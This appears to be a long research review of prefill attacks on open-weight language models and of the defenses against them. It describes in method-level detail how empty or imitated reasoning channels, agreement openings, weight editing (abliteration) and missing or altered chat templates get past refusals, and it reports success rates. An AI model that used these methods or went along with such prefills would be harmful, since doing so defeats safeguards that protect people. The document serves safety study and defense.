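When the prefill was in the analysis channel, the model usually wrote a brief explanation of why it couldn't help and then refused. When the analysis channel was empty, at least one strategy worked for every request on this model and for 99.4% of requests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

The 25.1% figure depends heavily on the judges. Alone, gpt-oss-safeguard found a success on 40.2% of requests and Qwen3Guard on 84.4%. Without a prefill, Qwen3Guard still flagged replies to 46.9% of requests, while the two judges agreed on a success for only 0.6%. Much of what Qwen3Guard flags probably has little practical use, so the lower figures seem more believable, but the disagreement makes the analysis channel's resistance less certain than it would appear from a single number. The judges agree almost completely in the empty-channel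 arrangement.

The table's first column shows that emptying gpt-oss's analysis channel, without writing any of the answer, raised the rate from 0.6% to 29.6%. Closing the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 instead lowered its rate over 115 plain requests from 83.2% to 14.0%. This makes sense if gpt-oss uses its reasoning to decide whether to refuse, whereas DeepSeek-R1 uses it to work out the answer. In HiddenLayer's tests, Gemma 4 also kept to the order of roles less reliably with its reasoning off.

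In the analysis channel, general-purpose prefills worked poorly, but one that imitated the model's own reasoning worked well. gpt-oss usually begins its reasoning with a short safety check, so the researchers wrote a prefill that imitated this check and concluded that the request was acceptable. This one strategy worked on 92.2% of requests, and the researchers say they did no extensive prompt engineering. The replies averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies with an empty channel. Ye and colleagues got a similar result by putting imitation reasoning in a user message, so the model seems to follow reasoning in its own style wherever it appears.

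Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant model in the main comparison. A prefill that imitated its reasoning about harm raised the success rate of the best single strategy from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early after that prefill raised it to 83.8%.

### DeepSeek V4 Flash

These tests predate DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model released in April 2026. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested it and two closed models on 100 requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful prompts. They ran the models with and without supplied reasoning that planned a harmful answer. In both cases, they tried three openings for the answer: no supplied text, general agreement, and agreement that named the request.

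| Text supplied | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| General agreement | 19% | 78% | 1% |
| Agreement naming the request | 56% | 83% | 1% |
| Reasoning and general agreement | 65% | 99% | 1% |
| Reasoning and agreement naming the request | 76% | 97% | 0% |

Reasoning alone had no measurable effect, but it made a prefilled answer much more effective on the first two models. The closed models have no field for reasoning, so the researchers put imitation reasoning at the start of the visible reply. They had to use a compatibility interface for Gemini because Google's main interface no longer accepts prefills.

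The two studies tested different things, so the zero for reasoning alone doesn't necessarily contradict the results for DeepSeek-R1, where text in the reasoning stage was enough. Struppek and colleagues supplied only the beginning of the reasoning and counted harmful text that the model added to it. Brůna and colleagues supplied a whole chain of reasoning that ended in a complete sentence and announced the answer. They think a refusal can still follow naturally after that sentence, whereas an unfinished sentence of agreement leaves few ways to continue.

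Style may be another reason. An old uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, wrote the supplied reasoning, probably in a style quite unlike DeepSeek's. Ye and colleagues found that imitation reasoning mostly stops working when it lacks the target model's characteristic style. Nobody has tried reasoning in V4 Flash's own style in this setup, so it is too early to conclude that prefilled reasoning is harmless by itself.

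V4 Flash sometimes recovers from a prefill. When the prefill expressed general agreement, the model began a harmful answer and then broke it off in 22% of cases, which the table doesn't count as successes. V4 Flash was also the study's only automated judge, and a manual check of 100 of its ratings agreed with 92. The researchers reached all three models through their companies' APIs, so the figures may include the effects of filters that a host of the open weights wouldn't have, and Claude's near-zero rates can't be credited to training alone.

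Less is known about other open models from 2026. Yang, Zhao and Li report that their defense substantially lowers the success of prefill attacks on models including Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which implies that these small models are vulnerable without it.

### What prefilling costs in ability

A prefill that gets past a refusal is less useful if it also makes the model worse at the task. Struppek and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions. They wrote openings in the style of each strategy for these harmless questions and compared the accuracy of the resulting replies with that of ordinary ones.

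With an empty analysis channel, almost all strategies lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on MATH-500 by 10 to 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2%. The imitated directive lowered it by 17.4 points and the invented citation by 37.7. On GPQA Diamond, the average loss was 14.8 points from a baseline of 70.3%. Skipping the reasoning can't explain all of the loss, because every strategy skipped it and the losses still varied by more than 40 points. Some openings apparently lead the model into a bad way of solving a problem.

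The two Qwen3-Next models, which could still reason, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most strategies, and their GPQA Diamond scores dropped fairly little. On gpt-oss-120b, the prefill that imitated the safety check left the reasoning stage open and lowered the model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. A host can therefore get past the refusals of gpt-oss and keep most of the model's ability, but not with the simplest method.

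How much this matters depends on the request. Most of the ClearHarm requests ask for general information, which a model can recall without much reasoning. The researchers did not test highly specialised technical requests, and they note that attack success and output quality could differ on those. The losses in mathematics suggest that an empty reasoning stage would hurt performance on such requests, but this is an inference from harmless problems.

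They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since this would have taken sensitive expertise. They expect most of them to be largely right because the same models are accurate on ordinary questions. This is plausible for well-known facts, but the judges can only assess whether a reply looks helpful, so a confident answer with a serious error would count as a success.

### Compared with editing the weights

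A host can also remove refusals by changing the model. A common method, abliteration, finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and edits the weights so that they no longer add anything along that direction. Struppek and colleagues ran edited versions of three models on the same requests, five times each, without prefills.

| Model | Edited weights, 5 attempts | Best prefill strategy, 5 attempts | Any prefill strategy, 115 attempts |
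|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefilled with an empty reasoning stage | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100.0% |

With equal numbers of attempts, editing works better than the other method on all three models, and much better on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers instead compare the first column with the last and conclude that the two methods are about equally effective.

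GPT-5.2 also compared the best replies from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it chose the prefilled replies in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking, it chose the edited versions' replies in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases, respectively. With the model-specific prefill, Qwen3-Next Thinking's prefilled replies won 28.5% of the comparisons. The prefilled side seems to have had an advantage here, because its best reply could be picked from many more attempts.

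*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that editing the weights was much more effective than prefilling on Llama 3.1 8B models to which researchers had added extra safeguards. On some smaller models, combining the two worked better than either alone. However, the study used generic prefills, and prefills that expressed general agreement were also among the weakest in the larger test. The result is therefore better evidence about generic prefills than about what a host could do with a better one.

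Someone has to edit the weights only once, though this may make the model slightly worse at everything. The result is a different file that anyone can download and use without further effort. A host has to add a prefill to every request, but the model file remains exactly as its developer released it, so inspecting the file would not reveal the prefill.

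## Why does a model continue a reply it would not have started, and can training prevent it?

A prefill doesn't change the model file, so whatever makes the model refuse is still in the weights. Either the prefill somehow switches the refusal off, or the refusal only ever covered the beginning of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue for the second explanation, which they call shallow safety alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest much as it was in the base model.

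### The first few tokens

Let h be a harmful answer to a request x, with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The model then never writes the answer on its own, but if a host supplies h₁, the first factor no longer applies and the model is certain to write the rest.

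To see how close real models come to this, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They fed each answer, token by token, to a chat model and to the base model it came from. At each position they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵥ P_chat(v) × log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

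The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. If both models give every token the same probability, D is zero. If the chat model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.76. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones.

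In a second experiment, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its reply with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. A base model has had no safety training, but in the text it was trained on, people who begin by declining usually don't go on to help. A model can therefore look safe if it has merely learned to start with a refusal, and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

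Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model wrote itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad beginning that it could learn to recover from.

The divergence measurement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Halfway through a list of instructions, often only a few next words make sense, so two models may make similar predictions there even if they were trained differently. The measurement also can't show whether the chat model no longer represents the harm or still represents it and continues anyway.

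### What the model still registers

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined why a model continues a reply it would not have started by looking inside small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. Prefilling the reply with a few words of general agreement cut the model's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier like the role probes described earlier, to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model complied with after the prefill scored 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for benign requests. The prefill could not have changed these scores, because the network computes each position only from the text up to that point. The experiment shows that a strong internal sign of harm isn't enough to stop the model. The sign still matters somewhat,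 since under a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance.

Kwon then edited the activations during the reply to find out where refusal fails. One edit shifted them in the direction that the probe associates with harm:

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Only where the model starts writing | 9% |
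| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Everywhere | 41% |

The edits covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens, so the "first half" is only the prefill and about seven tokens of a reply that might run to hundreds. When Kwon edited only the generated tokens' positions, and not the prefill's, the model refused in at most 3% of replies.

This edit shows that a stronger harm signal early in the reply can cause a refusal, but not that the model complied because the signal was weak there. Any disturbance might also stop the model from complying. In a related run, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, while random shifts of the same size restored 14% on average. A cruder edit, which replaced the whole activation where the reply begins, restored every refusal, but Kwon rightly discards that result because a replacement taken from benign requests did the same.

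Kwon's next edit used more than the harm signal. Kwon averaged the difference between the activations in ordinary refusals and in prefilled replies on 260 requests, then added it to prefilled replies on 100 others. Refusals rose to 74% when the edit covered the first half, while a random edit of equal size restored none. Refusals of benign requests under the same prefill rose only from 12% to 18%. The model's internal state in the first few tokens is therefore enough to determine whether it refuses, but this edit can't show whether the model normally arrives at a refusal the same way.

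The last edit tested how the prefill continues to affect the reply. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier positions when it computes a new token. When Kwon cut the attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Refusals were only 1% when the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was cut, and 4% when the later tokens' attention to the prefill was cut. The model evidently keeps drawing on the prefill early in the reply. But three quarters of replies still didn't refuse, so this is only part of the mechanism. The edit also can't affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last token of the prefill.

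Most of the prefill's effect appears to come from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it has been given. Kwon also cut this link in the base version of the same model, which has no safety training and so no safety mechanism for the prefill to suppress. Harmful content still fell from 64% to 25% of replies, and a matched cut elsewhere had no effect. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%. Safety training affects what happens once the prefill's influence weakens, since the chat model then starts refusing and the base model has no tendency to refuse.

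Kwon's finding fits Qi and colleagues' account and adds that the model does recognise the harm. It also places the weakness in the opening as a whole rather than in a single opening token. But Kwon ran the full set of edits on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and counted refusals by matching stock phrases. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, where the prefill was less effective, the increase in refusals did not clearly reappear. The study also does not cover reasoning models such as gpt-oss, which seem to decide whether to refuse in a stage that a host can leave empty.

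### Training on bad beginnings

If models can't recover because they never practise it, training can supply the practice. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each made of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal r. The training raised

P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

k was zero in half of the cases and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The resulting text is incoherent because it stops mid-answer and declines, so neither people nor models would have produced it on their own. The researchers also trained the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions, so that it wouldn't change in other ways.

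| Tokens of harmful answer prefilled | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training slightly reduced the model's general quality, with judges preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. It also weakened attacks that don't prefill the reply. One such attack adds a string to the request, optimised to make the model begin by agreeing, and its success rate on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. This supports the shallow account better than the divergence curve does, because the researchers changed what happens after a bad start, and several attacks became weaker as a result.

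The longest prefill in the table is well within the 100 tokens covered in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested longer ones. A Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters refused at most 1.3% of harmful requests after a 500-token harmful prefill. A version trained to recover from harmful prefills refused 47% to 61%, depending on the set of requests. The protection still weakens as the prefill gets longer, and Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of training to lead to an arms race over prefill length.

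Such a race might help attackers less than it seems to. Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers had to fine-tune a misaligned GPT model to supply the prefills. Someone who has 500 tokens of a high-quality harmful answer already has a model that will write it. Long prefills are more useful for testing whether a model has learned to stop at any point in a reply or only near the beginning.

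### Varied openings

The words of the prefill can vary as well as its length. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense designed mainly against abliteration, the weight edit described earlier. It trains the model so that its activations for harmful and benign requests overlap in the direction that abliteration removes. It also trains the model to refuse after an affirmative opening. For each harmful request, every training step draws a new opening from a pool of 86, which range from formal to terse and include headings and numbered lists. The tests used different openings.

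The researchers measured harm with a classifier that scores each reply from 0 to 1, so the results are average scores, not success rates. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training lowered the average score under prefilling from 0.339 to 0.036. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.101 to 0.022 with the full training, but only to 0.062 without the forced openings. With the openings but without the part that makes harmful and benign requests overlap, it was 0.010, so the resistance to prefilling doesn't depend on that part, which protects against abliteration.

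Other methods in the comparison show that a low harm score can mislead, because a model may also refuse benign requests. LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, had an average prefill score of 0.003, but the smallest Llama model trained with it refused 86% of benign requests that looked risky. Models with INSEP kept almost all of their scores on a general knowledge test, but Phi-4 with INSEP refused about 22% of such benign requests. Undefended models refused at most about 10%.

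Training on forced openings does not help every method equally. ART, another defense against abliteration, also trains on harmful openings, yet it scored 0.302 on Qwen2.5-7B, worse than the undefended model. Adding INSEP's prefill training to a method called ReFAT lowered its score from 0.532 to 0.199, still twice the undefended model's. The rest of the training evidently matters as much as the examples of recovery.

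The INSEP tests used affirmative openings, some with the request turned into a heading. Struppek and colleagues found general agreement much less effective than an invented citation or an imitated directive, and the INSEP tests included neither. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) covers this gap better in its design, because it trains models on 23 prefills per harmful request, modelled on Struppek's strategies. It also corrects for how often each model complies without a prefill.

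Training that doesn't target prefills can still improve resistance to them. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) targets attacks in the prompt, but it also reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Prefills still worked at least 83.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, and the paper concludes that some models may need training on prefills as well.

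*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with a standard method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Average suppression of an unsafe reply's tokens, measured from the 20th to the 100th token, was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with staged training. This difference is the paper's explanation for why its staged models resist prefilling better, which is plausible given the results of Qi and colleagues.

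### How long the training lasts

All of these methods work from the weights alone, so a host can't remove them by leaving out a message or a token, but it can train the model again. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of a small Llama model on harmful examples for 100 steps. INSEP's harm score rose to 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was also still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, though less so in several cases.

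They also designed a form of fine-tuning that keeps the first few tokens' probabilities close to their original values. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples with this method raised its attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. A company can impose the method on customers who fine-tune a model through its service, but someone with the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

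### Stopping, restarting and checking again

A model can also learn to write a reserved token that tells the host's software to discard the reply so far and start again. The weights determine when the model writes the token, but the host's software has to carry out the restart, so a host can prevent it by ignoring the token or blocking the model from generating it. A model that recovers by writing an ordinary refusal doesn't need this cooperation from the host.

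Zhang and colleagues put the whole check in the software. About every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation and inserts the assistant marker, which normally opens the model's turn, in the middle of the copied reply. The model then writes up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and the model continues the original reply.

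This works because safety training repeatedly had the model decide whether to refuse right after this marker, so it makes that decision there even when the text above is its own half-finished answer. A service that closes a customer's prefill and adds a new cue has a similar effect. On most of the well-aligned models, the method raised the refusal rate back above 95% at all the prefill lengths tested. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill, but more than 95% with the added check, even after a 500-token prefill.

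A version that uses less compute has the model write nothing extra. The software inserts the marker, passes the activations there to a simple classifier, and stops the reply if the classifier detects harm. This caught nearly all harmful prefills up to 2,500 tokens long, including on a DeepSeek model that often didn't refuse when allowed to write. The activations at the marker distinguished harmful from benign replies far better than those at the last ordinary token. The word "assistant" alone often worked best.

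With the first version, the model can generate up to a fifth more tokens, though Zhang and colleagues consider this overhead negligible. They also report that the model refuses few benign requests with either version.

Zhang and colleagues found harmful and benign requests hard to separate at the very start of the reply, whereas Kwon's probe separated them almost perfectly just before the reply began. The choice of requests probably explains most of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues included requests disguised to get past safety training and Kwon used plain ones. On harmful requests worded differently from those it had trained on, Kwon's probe gave an average score of only 0.49. Prefills don't affect a check on the prompt, because they come after it, but such a check can still miss a disguised request. A check during the reply can also use what the model has written so far.

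| Defense | Result under prefilling | What a host has to do to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Qi and colleagues | Attack success 42–57% before, 3–5% after | Fine-tune the model |
| INSEP | Average harm score 0.339 before, 0.036 after | Fine-tune the model |
| Inserted marker, Zhang and colleagues | Refusals near zero before, above 95% after on most well-aligned models | Not run the check |
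| Inserted marker with a classifier | Refusals near zero before, nearly 100% after | Not run the check |

The studies used different models, prefills and scores, so their results can't be ranked against each other. The checks work best on long prefills, and they suit a company that serves an open model to customers who can prefill replies. They don't restrict the company itself or anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware.

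### Noticing and resisting

A model that could tell its own words from a host's might not need practice with every kind of opening. There is some evidence that models can do this, at least internally. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about its next token, using entropy:

H = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the other models. Each model's next-token predictions were less uncertain on its own answers than on any other model's. The entropy H measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one token is certain to come next and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

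The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference, and neither did chat models with about 2 billion parameters. The difference grew with model size, reaching between 0.1 and 0.4 at 70 billion. In OLMo-3, which was published in versions from each stage of training, the difference first appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, and only for text in the assistant's turn. After later training, it also appeared for text elsewhere. Part of the cause is an internal signal of how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own predictions. An unexpected word makes the model's predictions of what follows less certain, and so does a prefill on a different topic from the one the model was about to write about.

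A model can be less sure of the next word and still write it. G. and Lindsey also found that models can report when someone has prefilled their reply, but through a different mechanism that operates only just before they answer the question. A model may therefore react to text it didn't write without being able to report it, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues, in the study of prefilled preferences discussed earlier, found the same split in behavior. Across all their models, whether a model noticed the insertion when asked was almost unrelated to whether it resisted by moving away from the inserted position, with a correlation of 0.08. Claude Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

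| Where the text was inserted | Noticed but went along | Resisted without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Whether a model notices inserted reasoning depends mostly on the style of the text. When another model rephrased the reasoning, Anthropic's models noticed it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. What the text argues for has more effect on resistance. In every model, the odds of moving away from the text's conclusion were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text opposed the model's usual choice than when it supported it. A model that returns to its usual choice may therefore be following a strong preference without noticing the interference. Recovery from a harmful prefill could work the same way, which would agree with Kwon's description of refusal as something the model falls back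 on.

How often a model detects inserted text depends on how it is asked. Under the most favorable conditions, Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models beforehand made them notice and resist insertions more, but also led them to disown text that nobody had altered. Models hardly ever mention altered text unprompted. In a test of 14 models on conversations with replaced assistant turns, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement while continuing the conversation.

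Some of what looks like self-recognition comes from irrelevant clues. Several models more often identified a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. In another test, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the transcripts, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags.

Checking who wrote the start of a reply is therefore a poor defense against the host. A host can imitate the model's style, and models detected fewer insertions when the text imitated their own replies. A model that rejected all foreign text would also break ordinary uses of prefilling, such as finishing an interrupted answer. Recovery training avoids both problems because it teaches the model to stop when the content is harmful, whoever wrote the beginning.

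## What happens when the chat template is wrong or has been tampered with?

A template mismatch occurs when the host's software formats a prompt differently from the prompts the model was trained on. This is usually an accident. For example, the software may omit a marker, or someone may fine-tune a model in one format and serve it in another. A mismatch can also be deliberate. A host may change the template to relabel messages, or whoever supplied the model file may have changed it without telling the host.

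A mistake in the chat template often produces no error message. The host still gets fluent replies and may conclude that the model is not very good.

### A missing cue

The effect can be large, as it was with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own API with a copy of the model running on vLLM. The test had 4,000 requests, some of which called for a tool. Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls, all in valid form. The copy on vLLM attempted 248, of which 218 were valid.

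The main fault was a missing cue for the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a setting to the template function only if the function declares that setting by name. Kimi's function accepted the setting that adds the cue but didn't declare it, so vLLM silently left it out. The prompt ended right after the user's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of starting a reply. The engineer found the cause by running the template separately and sending the finished text to vLLM's completions interface, which eliminated most of the failures.

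A second fault affected the conversation history when an earlier assistant message contained a tool call and no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt as code, brackets included.

The third fault involved tool call IDs, which must have a particular format for Kimi K2. If the history came from another system and used a different format, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM then discarded the new call. Moonshot's API avoids this by rewriting all the earlier IDs before the model reads them.

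After Moonshot corrected the template, the model attempted 1,325 tool calls and 1,007 were valid, according to the article's table (its text gives 971). Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents these errors by restricting which tokens the model can choose, which vLLM did not do at the time. Some of the model's apparent reliability on the official service therefore came from surrounding software that isn't part of the published weights.

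### Checking the hosts

Customers who rent an open model from a hosting company can't see the template. Moonshot AI acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that customers had no easy way to check. It responded with a public test of tool calling. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a program that runs the test. The program sends Moonshot's official prompts to a provider, then compares how each reply ends, and any tool calls it contains, with the results from Moonshot's API.

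Moonshot AI released a broader test with Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that customers had reported odd benchmark scores, many caused by the wrong sampling settings. But the company also found what it calls widespread differences between its own API and those of other providers. The test first checks that the provider enforces the right settings, then runs five benchmarks covering text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

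A failed check doesn't show that the template is at fault. The long mathematical answers, for example, are meant to catch memory errors and the effects of storing the weights at lower precision. Providers are also compared with Moonshot's own service, which renames tool calls and restricts tokens, so a provider that runs the published files unchanged could still fail to match it. None of the six checks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests or keeps to the order of roles, so a provider could pass all of them with a template that weakens both.

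Moonshot's API also checks that customers send back the model's earlier reasoning correctly when they continue a conversation in thinking mode, but OpenAI tells gpt-oss hosts to drop most earlier reasoning. A program that handles both models the same way will get at least one of them wrong. Moonshot AI gives no figures for how much this mistake hurts the model's performance.

### Refusals without the template

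The early demonstration that a wrong format also weakens refusals came from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to several chat models in different formats. In one condition they removed all the role markers. In the others they replaced the model's template with that of Vicuna, an older open model, or with ChatML, a format from OpenAI. A second model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each reply was harmful. These are the shares of harmful replies:

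| Model | Its own template | No template | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | – | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% | – |

Removing the template weakened refusals in all five models. Using another model's template had little effect on the two Llama models, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies with another model's template than with its own. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, however, using another model's template weakened refusals about as much as removing the template.

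Jiang and colleagues also tried counting every reply without a stock refusal as a failure. By that measure, Vicuna without a template failed on 90.6% of requests instead of 40.4%. Many of its replies were apparently neither refusals nor useful answers, so 40.4% seems closer to the actual harm.

Removing the template also made other attacks more effective. One program that automatically generates jailbreak prompts got harmful replies from Llama 2 on 7.3% of requests with the template and 83.3% without it.

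This is probably because the model has learned to either refuse or comply right after the cue, a habit that Zhang and colleagues' inserted marker also relies on. Without the markers, the model is closer to a base model continuing a document.

This is mainly a weakness that a host can exploit or cause by mistake, because users can't remove a template that the host applies. The study presents it as an attack by users, but the researchers left Gemini and the Claude models out of this part of the study because their APIs gave customers no way to change the format.

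Training can reduce the harmful replies that wrong templates cause. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna for 20 passes on examples that included wrong formats, its rate of harmful replies without a template fell from 40.4% to zero. Its score on a test of general conversation also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02. Resistance to one wrong format doesn't automatically carry over to another. After only five passes, the model was safe without a template but still gave harmful replies to 33.3% of requests in ChatML.

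### Removing the template piece by piece

These models are old, but a newer study found a similar effect in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed progressively more of the format and measured how often the model gave harmful replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

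| What the model receives | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| The full chat template | 12.2% |
| No tokens for the start of the sequence or the end of a turn | 16.4% |
| No role labels | 22.3% |
| Plain headings for an instruction and a response | 35.4% |
| Only the request | 35.7% |

The weakening is gradual, so no single marker seems to be responsible. Budathoki and colleagues report that the effects of removing the role labels or the whole format vary more between models.

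The plain headings gave almost no protection, whereas Vicuna's template and ChatML preserved most refusals in the older Llama models, possibly because those two formats name a user and an assistant, as in a chat, while the headings only name parts of a task. This is a guess, since the studies used different models and requests.

Leaving out the template can make a model more accurate. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared six models on 200 math questions with one worked example in the prompt. All six scored higher without their chat template, most of them substantially. The plain format may have helped because base models are good at continuing from a worked example. A host that tests only accuracy could therefore have a good reason to drop the template and never notice how this affects refusals.

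### A missing system message

A correct template can still lack a message that the model's safety partly depends on. Meta recommended a system message telling Llama 2 to be helpful but safe. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested such messages, which they call safety prompts, on 400 harmful requests of kinds that models often fail to refuse. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

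The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave harmful replies to 2.75% of requests without the safety prompt and to none with it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt reduced the rate from 27.25% to 0.75%. But it also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a set of school math problems from 20.3% to 6.5%, so a host might remove the prompt just to make the model more useful.

### One format for fine-tuning and another for use

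Many hosts fine-tune a model, and the usual advice is to use the same template before and after. Lyu and colleagues found that this can make the model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless school math problems and varied whether they included a safety prompt during training and in use.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Math accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
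| No fine-tuning | No | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Training and using the model with the safety prompt produced the highest rate of harmful replies in the table. Adding the prompt only after training produced the lowest rate, but reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. The same method lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 27% to 4.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

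A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to comply with every request in the format used for training. If that format includes the safety prompt, the model learns to associate the prompt with ordinary helpful work. Switching to a different safety prompt after fine-tuning didn't fully restore refusals, which fits this explanation. But Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well.

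Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped too, though mostly on requests that resembled those examples. The researchers wrote 100 requests that began like a math problem and ended with something harmful. A model whose training data included 2,483 refusal examples still complied with 12% of these requests when the safety prompt was present during both training and use, and with 4% when it was present only during use.

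Budathoki and colleagues found a similar pattern in distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger model's token probabilities. They trained each small model on harmless instructions, either in the chat template or in plain text, and always tested it with its chat template. For each model, the table gives the share of harmful replies on the benchmark with the largest gap between the two training formats.

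| Small model | Before | Trained in plain text | Trained in the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

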